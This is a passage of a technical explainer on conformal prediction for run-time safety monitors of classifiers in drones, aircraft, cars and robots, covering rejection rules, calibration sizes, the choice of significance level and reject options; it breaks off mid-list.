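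Under the all-labels rule, the share of hazards can be slightly higher among accepted outputs than it was before monitoring. Suppose the monitor rejects 5% of the 980 benign outputs, as ε = 0.05 allows, and none of the 20 hazardous ones. Hazards then make up 2.1% of the 951 accepted outputs, compared with 2% of the original 1,000.

### When the hazard depends on the output

So far, each label has been either always hazardous or always benign. For the taxiing aircraft, and for monitors that must catch wrong labels, whether a label is hazardous depends on the output under review.

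Under the any-label rule, calibrating each label separately is not enough to bound the miss rate. Suppose a classifier is given 1,000 images of grass and labels 950 of them correctly. At ε = 0.05, label-conditional coverage allows 50 of the prediction sets to lack "grass", and these could be the sets for the 50 misclassified images. The rule could then accept all 50 wrong outputs, even though coverage for grass is 95% as required. This is realistic because the true label is also likely to score poorly on images the classifier gets wrong.

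The solution is to group the calibration examples by hazard status, meaning whether the true label made the system's output hazardous. Vovk proves that conformal prediction can give separate coverage for any categories that depend only on the trained model, the input and the label, and hazard status is such a category as long as the model's output counts as part of the input or follows from it. To test a candidate label y for a new input x, the monitor does the following:

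1. It checks whether y, if true, would make the current output hazardous.
2. If so, it compares the score of y with the scores of the hazardous calibration examples. If not, it compares the score with those of the benign examples.
3. It computes the p-value of y from that group alone and keeps y in the set if the p-value is larger than ε.

This gives P(Y ∉ C | hazardous) ≤ ε, so the three-step proof for the any-label rule limits the miss rate to ε. The calibration outputs must come from the system the monitor will check, because a different classifier would make different mistakes.

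Grouping by hazard status also requires less data when the hazard labels are fixed. The drone's designer can pool images of roads and people instead of collecting enough of each. But the guarantee then covers only hazards as a whole, so the monitor may miss one kind at a rate above ε.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two detectors small enough for cheap cameras. He set each alarm threshold using images that showed fire, smoke or both, then measured misses on other images and repeated the test on 200 random splits. With a target miss rate of 5%, the average was 4.8% or 4.9% in every configuration. The detectors raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke.

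However, in the standard configuration, the detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke. They met the overall target because they caught more than 99% of the images with both fire and smoke. Smoke alone is often the first sign of a fire, so a designer might want to calibrate on those images separately.

### An early warning system with a bound on misses

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the miss bound, which limits the error that matters most for safety, to robots and driver assistance in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, first released as a preprint in September 2021. Vovk had already described a spam filter, based on the same mathematics, that keeps the chance of mistaking email for spam at or below ε. This is the all-labels rule with spam as the hazard.

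Their system relies on a simulator or prediction model that estimates what will happen next. From this prediction it computes a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, where a low score means danger. The designer also needs M recorded situations that really did turn out to be unsafe. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the safety score that the system would have predicted for each of the M unsafe situations.
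2. Compute the score for the new situation and count how many of the M scores are lower, breaking ties at random.
3. Add one to this count and divide by M + 1. Call the result q.
4. Issue a warning if q ≤ 1 − ε.

The system therefore gives no warning only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the recorded unsafe ones. This is the any-label rule with "unsafe" as the only hazard label.

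The paper's main proposition limits the miss rate to at most ε + 1/(M + 1). The proof assumes only exchangeability. If the new situation is unsafe, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 unsafe scores, so q is equally likely to be any of the values 1/(M + 1), 2/(M + 1), …, 1. The share of these values above 1 − ε is at most ε + 1/(M + 1).

The extra 1/(M + 1) comes from rounding. With 50 unsafe examples and ε = 0.05, the system warns if the new score has rank 48 or lower out of 51. It misses the other three ranks, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% target. To correct this, Luo and colleagues subtract 1/(M + 1) from the target before running the algorithm. The system then also warns at rank 49, and the miss rate falls to 2/51, or 3.9%. The usual conformal threshold, which rounds up, gives the same result without the correction.

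The tests used two driving datasets, nuScenes and one from Lyft, with about 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. An existing model predicted how other road users would move. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the bound. On nuScenes, the system gave unnecessary warnings in well under 1% of safe situations.

Individual splits varied more than the paper suggests. For the Lyft data at ε = 0.02, it reports a variance of 0.00096 in the miss rate and concludes that the rates cluster around the target. But the standard deviation is then 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% target itself. Some of this spread probably comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test set, but the guarantee applies to an average over many calibrations, so the miss rate after any one calibration can exceed the target.

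In another test, the system had to warn when a robot arm was about to fail to pick up an object. At ε = 0.05, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false warnings for 11% of the successful grasps. When Luo and colleagues replaced the safety score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system gave false warnings for 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. Random scores don't distinguish failures from successes, so the system could catch nearly all failures only by warning on nearly every grasp.

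### How many examples does calibration need?

For a miss bound, what counts is the number of hazardous examples, and for a bound on false rejections, the number of benign ones. Let n be the number of calibration examples of the relevant kind, and m the number that the monitor would get wrong at a given threshold. The condition that Schirmer and colleagues use for their average guarantee simplifies to

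(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With m = 0, this gives the minimum of 1/ε − 1 examples, which is 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01. With fewer examples, the any-label rule has to reject everything and the all-labels rule has to accept everything.

Luo and colleagues prove a lower bound on false rejections for all warning systems, not just their own, that use only the new score's rank among the scores of the n unsafe examples. The bound also covers systems that sometimes warn at random. If such a system guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, its false-rejection rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With nine unsafe examples and ε = 0.05, it must warn in at least half of all safe situations.

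With the minimum of 19 hazardous examples at ε = 0.05, the threshold has to be low enough to catch all of them, so the lowest-scoring example sets the threshold even if it is atypical. With 199 examples, the threshold can be high enough to miss the nine lowest-scoring ones, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05.

In some images that people had labelled as fire or smoke, including one of a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers, the fire detector detected nothing and gave a score of zero. If a calibration set of only 19 images included one of these, the threshold would be zero and the monitor would raise an alarm for every image. Luo and colleagues find that a modest margin above the minimum number of unsafe examples is enough in practice, and suggest using about 1.5/ε − 1, or roughly 30 for ε = 0.05.

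*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its monitor for each task on 19 successful runs, the minimum for ε = 0.05. The threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and the expected false-rejection rate is 5%. The actual rate depends heavily on which 19 runs the designers recorded. If the runs are independent, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that the monitor will flag more than one successful run in ten.

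A designer who wants assurance about the one monitor that will actually be used needs more data. The usual form of this stronger guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the true error rate is at most ε. Vovk gives an exact condition for it. If the threshold catches all n hazardous calibration examples, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. For 95% confidence, a designer therefore needs 59 hazardous examples to limit the miss rate to 5% and 299 to limit it to 1%:

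| Limit on the miss rate | Examples for a guarantee on average | Examples for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

This weakens one of Luo and colleagues' arguments for their approach, that a high-confidence guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², against 1/ε for a guarantee on average. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that is very cautious when errors are rare. For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, it would require about 600 unsafe examples, ten times as many as Vovk's exact condition. Under Vovk's condition, the high-confidence guarantee needs about three times as many examples as the average one at either limit, which many designers could collect.

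Collecting hazardous examples can still be expensive or dangerous, so designers often simulate them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* describes a monitor that uses 50 simulated flights in which the aircraft exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, enough for any ε down to 1/51, or about 2%. The monitor compares each unsafe flight with the others, so the same 50 flights are used to both build and calibrate the classifier. The paper repeats the procedure with ten different sets of 50 flights and tests each monitor on 500 more. The average share of unsafe flights that had no alarm at least a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeded the limit was below ε.

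A designer can use simulated data for the miss bound because the any-label rule uses only hazardous examples for it. The simulator can run until it has produced enough of them, even if hazards are much rarer in real use. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to make unsafe ones more common in the calibration data, their results hardly changed. The simulated hazards must still resemble real ones, because the bound assumes that the two are exchangeable.

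## What changes when the significance level is raised?

A higher ε loosens the bounds on errors. Depending on the rule, it also makes a monitor reject more or fewer outputs.

The p-value of a label depends on the input and the calibration data but not on the significance level ε. A prediction set contains every label whose p-value is larger than ε, so raising ε can remove labels but never add any. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a software library for conformal prediction, calls such sets nested, meaning that the set at ε = 0.10 is always a subset of the set at ε = 0.05. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the theory, presents the choice of ε as a trade-off between reliability and informativeness.

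The prediction sets shrink in steps, because with n calibration examples every p-value is a multiple of 1/(n+1). With 19 examples, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.14 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.15 may remove some labels.

### How each rule responds

The any-label rule compares ε with an output's hazard p-value, which is the largest p-value among the hazard labels. The all-labels rule compares ε with the output's benign p-value, the largest among the benign labels. As ε rises, the any-label rule stops rejecting the output once ε reaches the hazard p-value, and the all-labels rule starts rejecting it once ε reaches the benign p-value.

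In the drone example, these changes come at 0.06 and 0.40 for image A (probably grass) and at 0.30 and 0.04 for image B (probably road).

As ε rises, each output's verdict changes at most once under either rule. Under the any-label rule, the verdict can change only from rejection to acceptance, for hazardous and benign outputs alike, so the detection rate and the false-rejection rate both fall or stay the same. Under the all-labels rule, it can change only from acceptance to rejection, so both rates rise or stay the same.

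As the significance level rises, the single-label rule can reject an output while its prediction set contains several labels, accept it when one label is left, and reject it again when the set is empty. The rule's rejection rate usually falls at first, as ambiguous sets shrink, and then rises as empty sets appear.

An any-label monitor that rejects empty sets can also change its verdict twice as ε rises. It accepts an output only if ε is at least the hazard p-value and below the benign one. For image A, this range runs from 0.06 to 0.40. Image B has no such range, so the drone does not land there at any ε. Under this convention, raising ε never makes the monitor accept an output whose best-fitting label is a hazard.

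At the two ends of the scale, the rules behave as follows:

| Rule | ε near 0 | ε near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-label, empty sets accepted | rejects everything | accepts nearly everything |
| Any-label, empty sets rejected | rejects everything | rejects nearly everything |
| All-labels | accepts everything | rejects nearly everything |
| Single-label | rejects everything | rejects nearly everything |

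The lower limit is exact because, with n calibration examples, no label can be excluded from the prediction set while ε is below 1/(n+1). *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (2025) works through a case with two calibration examples, where this limit is 1/3.

The upper limit is only approximate, because a label that fits the input at least as well as every calibration example has a p-value of 1. This can happen often when many scores tie. Boursinos and Koutsoukos found that one score for their wall-following robot left several plausible labels for 38.6% of the test inputs even at ε = 1. Their algorithm keeps a label whose p-value equals ε. With the strict inequality used here, every set would be empty at ε = 1.

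### A traffic sign at three levels

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, show the sets shrinking for a single image. The image comes from a German collection of traffic signs with 43 labels and shows a "turn left" sign. These were the plausible labels:

| ε | Plausible labels |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to just below 0.003 | turn left, keep right, straight ahead or right, slippery road |
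| 0.003 to just below 0.018 | turn left, keep right |
| 0.018 to 0.1 | turn left |

A label leaves the prediction set when the significance level ε reaches its p-value, so "keep right" had a p-value of about 0.018 and "turn left" a p-value of at least 0.1.

If the monitor checks whether the classifier's answer, "turn left", is correct, every other label is a hazard label. The any-label and single-label rules therefore both accept the answer once ε reaches 0.018, while the all-labels rule accepts it throughout this range. If the monitor instead checks a plan to turn left, and the designer counts only "straight ahead or right" as a hazard label, the any-label rule accepts the plan once ε reaches 0.003. The single-label rule still rejects the plan until ε reaches 0.018, even though the designer does not count "keep right" as a hazard label.

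A second example uses a 60 km/h sign. The label "80" drops out at ε = 0.004 and "50" at 0.006. For a car that plans to drive at 60, only "50" is a hazard label. It is also the last wrong label to drop out, so here the any-label and single-label rules accept the plan at the same significance level.

Across a whole test set, the effect of ε depends on how many ambiguous sets there are to begin with. Two of the monitors in the 2021 paper by Boursinos and Koutsoukos show the two phases of the single-label rule:

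| Monitor | ε | Several labels plausible | True label missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wall-following robot | 0.01 | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| Wall-following robot | 0.02 | 13.4% | 1.5% |
| Wall-following robot | 0.062 | 0% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.003 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.02 | 0% | 2.1% |

For the robot, doubling ε from 0.01 to 0.02 removed most of the ambiguous sets. The traffic-sign monitor had no ambiguous sets left at ε = 0.003, so a higher ε could only turn sets with one label into empty ones. At ε = 0.02, the true label was missing from an extra 1.8% of sets, all of which had contained only the true label at 0.003. Raising ε beyond 0.003 therefore made this monitor reject outputs it had correctly accepted.

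### With two labels, both rules follow one curve

Suppose a monitor has one benign label and one hazard label. The model gives each input a single hazard score u between 0 and 1, and higher values mean more danger. The nonconformity score is 1 − u for the hazard label and u for the benign label. Each label may have its own threshold, but the thresholds are global, meaning that they are the same for every input. We can then show that the two rules offer the same choices:

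1. The hazard label is plausible if 1 − u is at or below its threshold, which means that u is at or above some cutoff. The any-label rule rejects exactly these outputs.
2. The benign label is plausible if u is at or below its threshold. The all-labels rule rejects the other outputs, those with u above this cutoff.
3. Both rules therefore reject an output when u is high enough. The detection rate and the false-rejection rate depend only on where the cutoff lies, and either rule can place it anywhere if the designer chooses ε accordingly.

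If we plot the detection rate against the false-rejection rate for every cutoff, we get the model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Both rules move along this curve as ε rises, but in opposite directions.

The table gives an invented example. Each label has its own calibration set, large enough that the error rate each rule controls is practically equal to ε:

| Cutoff for u | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | ε for any-label | ε for all-labels |
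|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 95% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An any-label monitor at ε = 0.05 is the same as an all-labels monitor at ε = 0.20. The choice of rule determines which error rate the designer sets in advance and which one the designer measures by testing. Changing the rule does not improve the available combinations of the two rates, so a designer who wants 95% detection with 5% false rejections needs a better model.

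With small calibration sets, the two rules can reach slightly different points on the curve, because the any-label cutoff must equal the score of a hazardous calibration example and the all-labels cutoff must equal the score of a benign one. If hazardous examples are scarce, the any-label rule has fewer possible cutoffs.

The result also assumes that the any-label rule accepts empty sets. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) explains that in this setting, if the two labels' thresholds add up to more than 1, some sets may contain both labels but none can be empty. If they add up to less than 1, some sets may be empty but none can contain both labels. The example switches from the first case to the second at ε = 0.10. For scores between 0.4 and 0.7, both labels are plausible at ε = 0.05 and neither is plausible at ε = 0.20.

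An any-label monitor that rejects outputs with empty sets would therefore reject every output scoring above 0.4 at ε = 0.20, just as it did at ε = 0.05. It can never use the cutoff of 0.7. With two labels and one score, a designer who needs a false-rejection rate as low as 5% has to accept outputs with empty sets or switch to the all-labels rule.

The single-label rule rejects the range from 0.4 to 0.7 at both levels, because it rejects both two-label sets and empty sets. All its decisions stay the same, although coverage falls from 95% to 80%. Zwart points out this symmetry, which means that an operator cannot predict a monitor's behavior from coverage alone.

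### With more labels, the curves can separate

The proof works because, with two labels and one score, the benign p-value never rises when the hazard p-value does. With more labels, two labels can both have low p-values, or both have high ones, as when grass and road fit an image about equally well.

Suppose the drone's classifier gives these probabilities for two images, and all four labels share a threshold:

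| Image | Grass | Gravel | Road | People | Highest hazard | Highest benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The any-label rule rejects an image when its highest hazard probability is large enough, so it can reject E and accept F but never the reverse. The all-labels rule rejects an image when its highest benign probability is small enough, so it can reject F and accept E but never the reverse. No choice of levels therefore makes both rules reject the same one of these images and accept the other. The any-label rule ranks this pair better if images like E are roads more often than images like F, and the all-labels rule ranks it better if images like F are roads more often. To find out which rule is better overall, the designer has to measure both curves on labelled data.

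A designer who doesn't need to tell one hazard from another can restore the shared curve by calibrating the monitor on the sum of the hazard labels' probabilities. The sum is 0.45 for E and 0.38 for F, and the monitor again has two labels and one score.

Even two labels are not enough if each has an independent score. If a monitor separately measures the distance to known safe examples and to known unsafe ones, a strange input can be far from both. The thresholds also have to be global. If a designer sets one pair for day and another for night, each rule shifts its cutoffs in its own way, and the overall curves may differ.

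### A sweep of ε in flight testing

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* meets the condition of a single score. The score is the distance from the aircraft's predicted state to the nearest unsafe state, minus the distance to the nearest safe one. Low scores mean danger. If the designers had calibrated the same score on safe states, the resulting monitor would have followed the same curve of detections and false rejections at any given moment.

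In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder for one second in each direction. A flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. The monitor uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead.

The test with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and 500 test flights, in which miss rates stayed below ε, covered many significance levels. At each level, it also measured classification power, the share of safe flights without any alert, which equals one minus the false-rejection rate per flight. High power is hard to achieve here because a single alert at any moment makes a safe flight count as a false rejection.

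The experiment also compared the monitor with four simpler versions. One dropped the prediction step, and one replaced it with a general method for compressing data. The other two ignored the distances and used only the sideways acceleration, either the current value or the predicted one. Three of the simpler versions also kept their average miss rates below ε, but the one based on predicted acceleration went slightly over. The paper attributes this to averaging over only ten fits. That is plausible because, at ε = 0.1, the true miss rate of a monitor calibrated on 50 unsafe flights has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so an average over ten fits can easily be off by a point.

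Power varied much more between the versions. The full monitor had good power across the whole range of ε, and only the version based on predicted acceleration did better. That version also missed more unsafe flights, so part of its advantage may come from alerting less often, which also means fewer false alerts. The version with data compression had poor power, though it met the same bound on misses. A team that gets too many false alerts at its chosen ε might therefore try to improve the score before raising ε.

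### What the level does not determine

For monitors like these, with two labels and thresholds that stay fixed after calibration, Zwart's paper proposes that operators look at a table of eight numbers. The prediction set may contain only the first label, only the second, both or neither, and the table splits each of these four cases by the true label. The operator fills in the table from labelled outputs not used in calibration. Adding up cells then gives every rate for every rule at that ε. Under the any-label rule, for example, the misses are the hazardous outputs whose set contains only the benign label, plus those with an empty set if the monitor accepts these.

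Zwart filled in such tables for chemical tests from Tox21, a collection of toxicity data. These are not run-time monitors, but the arithmetic is the same. For each label, he calibrated for 90% coverage with 90% confidence. If we treat "active" as the hazard label, his figures for two of the tests give these approximate rates:

| Rule | Rate | Stress-response test | Nuclear-receptor test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
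| Any-label | Detection | 93% | 98% |
| Any-label | False rejection | 32% | 92% |
| All-labels | Detection | 72% | 57% |
| All-labels | False rejection | 8% | 6% |

Both tests had the same target, and both any-label monitors missed fewer than 10% of the active compounds. But one rejected about a third of the inactive compounds, while the other rejected nearly all of them. In the second test, 84% of the prediction sets contained both labels, so the model could rarely tell active compounds from inactive ones at this significance level.

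Zwart also varied the levels for a model that predicts whether a molecule dissolves in water. In one comparison, ε rose from 0.125 to 0.15 for insoluble molecules and from 0.05 to 0.15 for soluble ones, and the required confidence for soluble molecules fell slightly. The expected number of sets with both labels dropped from 785 to 514 per 1,000 molecules, while the number of soluble molecules the model wrongly ruled out rose from 3 to 12 per 1,000. This increase is very uncertain, because the data contained only 53 soluble molecules and the interval for the first estimate, 0 to 35, lies within the interval for the second, 0 to 58. The published counts for the second setting also leave 91 molecules per 1,000 unaccounted for.

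### Setting ε from a requirement or a budget

A designer can choose the significance level ε from a safety requirement. Suppose 20 in 1,000 outputs are hazardous and the system can tolerate one accepted hazard per 1,000 outputs. The monitor may then miss 5% of the hazards, so the designer uses the any-label rule with hazard-specific calibration at ε = 0.05 and measures how many benign outputs it rejects. Boursinos and Koutsoukos note that the ideal level for a safety-critical system would be 0, but every label would then be plausible.

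The designer may need a lower ε than the requirement implies, because the bound holds only on average over calibration sets. Zwart simulated a coverage target of 90% with 100 calibration examples and 100 later cases. At the usual ε of about 0.10, coverage over the later cases fell short in 41% of the simulations. His correction lowered ε to about 0.06, and coverage then fell short in fewer than 10%. With 500 calibration examples, an ε of 0.068 was low enough.

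The designer can also start from the number of rejections the system can handle. If the limit is on false rejections, the designer can use it directly as ε under the all-labels rule. If the limit is on all rejections, the designer can use the any-label rule and find ε from recent outputs. Suppose human reviewers can handle 50 rejections per 1,000 outputs. The designer ranks 1,000 recent outputs by their hazard p-values and sets ε to the 51st largest, so at most 50 of them have a hazard p-value above ε. No one has to label these outputs, because the rejection rate does not depend on the true labels.

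The resulting ε is the limit on the share of hazards missed under that budget. If ε is 0.30, the monitor may miss up to 30% of the hazards. If the safety requirement allows only 5%, no level satisfies both the requirement and the budget, and the designer needs a better model or more reviewers.

For the single-label rule, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting the error rate among accepted outputs against the rejection rate for many values of ε, so that the user can choose an acceptable combination. Because this rule's rejection rate can fall and then rise as ε increases, two values of ε may give the same rejection rate.

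### Tuning and the need for fresh data

A third approach is to try many levels on labelled data and keep the one that works best by some measure, such as expected loss. Boursinos and Koutsoukos choose the smallest ε at which no example in their validation data has more than one plausible label. This ε equals the largest second-highest p-value of any validation example, so a single ambiguous image can determine it. Adding validation data can raise it but never lower it.

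Raising the significance level until no prediction set contains several labels can also leave the monitor rejecting almost nothing. This happens with the margin score, which is the highest probability among the other labels minus the label's own probability. The score is negative for the most probable label and positive for all others, so removing every set with several labels lowers the threshold to about zero. At that threshold, almost every set contains only the most probable label, and a rule that accepts single-label sets accepts almost every output.

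Their results fit this explanation. With the margin score and a tuned ε of 0.109, the robot's prediction sets lacked the true label in 13.2% of the test cases, and the neural network on its own was wrong in the same share. For the traffic signs, the prediction sets lacked the true label in 3.4% of cases and the network was wrong in 3.5%.

The test error rate, meaning the share of prediction sets without the true label, also tended to exceed the tuned ε. In the 2020 paper, it was above ε in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and score, equal to ε in two and below it in one. The combinations share the same two test sets, so they are not independent, and some of the excess may be due to chance. But the paper also used the same data to calibrate the p-values and to choose ε, which can make a monitor look better than it is.

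Suppose a designer has 20 hazardous examples and chooses the most lenient cutoff that misses only one of them. The measured miss rate is 5%, but by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the chance of missing a new hazardous output is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. With 100 examples and five misses, the measured rate is still 5%, and the expected rate is 6 in 101, or 5.9%. Conformal calibration corrects for this difference when the designer fixes ε in advance, but it does not correct for trying several levels, scores or models and keeping the most attractive result.

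Zwart gives a related reason for keeping the data separate. If the threshold is the 91st smallest of 100 calibration scores, and no scores tie, exactly 91 scores are at or below it. Coverage measured on the calibration data will therefore always be 91%, however the monitor performs later.

Zwart recommends fixing the thresholds first and then testing the monitor on a separate audit set. Each hazardous output in the audit set is an independent trial of a fixed monitor, so standard formulas give a confidence limit on its miss rate. If the monitor misses two of 100 hazardous outputs, its true miss rate is below about 6.2% with 95% confidence. When there is too little data for an audit set, Zwart leaves out one example at a time, recalibrates on the rest, and tests the monitor on the example left out. In his simulations, the results were close to those from a separate audit set, but he recommends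 this method only for planning because it has no comparable guarantee.

The confidence limit applies to a level chosen before the audit. If a designer audits 20 levels and keeps the best, that level needs another audit on new data. Likewise, the designer who set ε from a review budget should recalibrate at that level on new hazardous examples, because the ranking used p-values from the old ones. The flight-testing monitor shows the pilot a p-value throughout the manoeuvre, which makes it easy to change ε in mid-flight, but its bound on misses holds only if the pilot chose ε beforehand.

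## How well does it work to reject every ambiguous output?

The single-label rule, which rejects an output unless exactly one label is plausible, needs no list of hazard labels. A designer can add it to almost any classifier, so it is the natural baseline for the any-label and all-labels rules. Its value depends on how well the monitor identifies answers that are likely to be wrong, and on whether a wrong answer is dangerous.

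### Chow's rule and its two constrained forms

Chow's rule is the best possible reject option for a classifier whose probabilities are correct. It assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong answer and a fixed loss c to every rejection. If the most likely label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject when 1 − p is larger than c. If c is 0.1, for example, it should answer only when p is at least 0.9. With two labels, p is always at least 0.5, so the classifier should never reject if c is 0.5 or more.

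The cost of a rejection is often hard to state. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, point out that errors and rejections may not even have the same units, as when a designer has to weigh injuries against minutes of delay. They analyse two alternatives that need no cost:

- The bounded-abstention model fixes a minimum acceptance rate and looks for the lowest error rate among accepted answers.
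- The bounded-improvement model fixes a maximum error rate among accepted answers and looks for the highest acceptance rate.

Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier ranks inputs by the chance that its answer is wrong and accepts every input below a threshold, and only the threshold differs between the problems. If many inputs lie exactly on the threshold, the classifier may have to accept some of them at random.

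Suppose 1,000 inputs fall into four groups:

| Inputs | Chance that the answer is wrong | Expected errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 |

If a rejection is treated as a tenth as bad as an error, Chow's rule accepts the first two groups, and 16 of the 800 answers (2%) are wrong. If the system has to answer at least 90% of inputs, it also accepts the third group, and the error rate rises to 36 in 900, or 4%. If the error rate can't exceed 3%, the system can accept the first two groups and about 47 randomly chosen inputs from the third. The 3% limit applies only to the average, so each of those 47 answers still has a 20% chance of being wrong.

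For the two constrained forms, only the order of the inputs matters. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if it ranks inputs in the same order as their true risk, and it does not have to be a probability. Chow's original rule is more demanding because it compares the probability itself with 1 − c, so an overconfident classifier can rank its answers perfectly and still accept too many.

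### The error rate among accepted answers

Conformal prediction can limit the error rate of a reject option even when the model's probabilities are wrong. An earlier section gave the limit ε / A, where A is the acceptance rate. For classifiers with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the exact error rate:

1. A prediction set with both labels always contains the true one, so it is never wrong.
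2. An empty set never contains the true label, so it is always wrong.
3. All other errors occur in sets with one label. Therefore ε = P(empty) + P(wrong | single) × P(single).
4. Solving for the error rate among single-label sets gives

P(wrong | single) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single)

The equation holds exactly if the sets miss the true label with probability exactly ε, which requires breaking ties between equal scores at random. Without random tie-breaking, the right-hand side is only an upper limit. The same is true when there are more than two labels, because a set with several labels can then miss the true one.

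The table shows an invented classifier that is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs. It uses one score and the same threshold for both labels:

| ε | Both labels | One label | Empty | Errors among single-label sets | Error rate among accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 400 | 600 | 0 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 50 | 6.3% |
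| 0.42 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 20 | 3.3% |

The error rate among accepted answers can be higher or lower than ε. At ε = 0.05, it is 6.3%, because all 50 errors fall on the 800 single-label sets, which the monitor accepts. At ε = 0.42, it is 3.3%, because 400 of the 420 errors are empty sets, which the monitor rejects.

An operator can estimate this error rate without labelling any new outputs. If n outputs produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimate is (nε − e) / s. The operator can then draw the error-reject curve, which is the plot of error rate against rejection rate described earlier.

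Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that the estimate is noisy at high ε, when there are many empty sets and few accepted answers. With 100 outputs at ε = 0.42, the invented classifier should produce about 40 empty sets. If it produces 44 instead, the estimate is (42 − 44) / 56, which is negative.

For the high-confidence guarantee described earlier, the paper runs the monitor at a lower level,

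ε − √(ln(1/δ) / (2h))

where h is the number of calibration examples and 1 − δ is the required confidence. With 500 examples, a limit of 10% and 90% confidence, the monitor has to run at about 5.2%. This correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and Vovk's exact condition would allow a level of about 8%.

The designer then has to put the right level into the error formula. Suppose 80% of the sets at the lowered level have one label and none are empty. The error rate among accepted answers is then at most 0.10 / 0.8, or 12.5%. The paper's printed formula puts the lowered level in the numerator, which would give 6.5%, but its derivation supports only the 12.5% limit.

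None of these calculations gives the miss rate. An operator who doesn't know the true labels cannot count the empty sets for hazardous and benign inputs separately, so the formula cannot separate the two error rates. It can give separate estimates for groups the operator can see, such as day and night, if each group has its own calibration.

#### Error-reject curves in practice

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew error-reject curves for three datasets. For the dataset on whether chemicals biodegrade, they used 100 training examples and a simple method that compares each new example with its nearest neighbour of each label. At most about 40% of the prediction sets had a single label at any value of ε, so the rule always rejected at least about 60% of the inputs.

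The invented classifier in the table can accept every input at ε = 0.10. The nearest-neighbour method scores each label separately, so the same ε can produce both empty sets and sets with two labels, and there may be no ε at which the monitor accepts nearly every input.

When two values of ε gave the same rejection rate on this dataset, the lower value had the lower error rate, but in the invented example their error rates are equal. On a spam dataset, the rule could reach very low error rates, but only by rejecting so much email that a user might not tolerate it.

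### Predicting whether a system can become unsafe

*Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019) applied a reject option to predicting, while a machine is running, whether it could reach an unsafe state within a short time. For an artificial pancreas, an unsafe state could be one in which the patient's blood sugar is too low. Exact methods can determine whether such a state is reachable, but they are too slow to use at run time.

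The paper therefore trains a small neural network on states labelled by an exact checker or a simulator. The network should output "unsafe" if the machine can reach an unsafe state in time, and "safe" otherwise. A wrong "safe" is the dangerous error, because the machine carries on when it should switch to a fallback.

Like the malware detector described earlier, the monitor checks the credibility of an answer (its own p-value) and its confidence (one minus the other label's p-value). It learns a separate threshold for each measure, while the single-label rule uses the same ε for both p-values:

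1. For each calibration state, the method calculates confidence and credibility without using that state's own score, and records whether the network was wrong.
2. Linear classifiers find the thresholds that best separate wrong answers from correct ones. They do this separately for wrong "safe" and wrong "unsafe" answers.
3. At run time, the monitor uses the stricter threshold for each measure. It rejects an answer if either its confidence or its credibility is too low.

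This rule is close to Chow's. The score is one minus the network's probability for a label, and both labels share one calibration set. As the network's probability for its answer rises, the answer's confidence and credibility never fall, except through random tie-breaking. Requiring a minimum for both is therefore the same as requiring a minimum probability, with the threshold learned from data instead of chosen by weighing errors against rejections.

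#### Learning from the rejected states

The first version rejected about 5% of states or more on most test systems, so Bortolussi and colleagues added active learning, in which the current monitor selects the most useful new training examples. It has two phases:

1. The monitor examines a large pool of random states, usually 100,000. The exact checker labels those that the monitor rejects, and the method adds them to the calibration data to refine the rejection rule.
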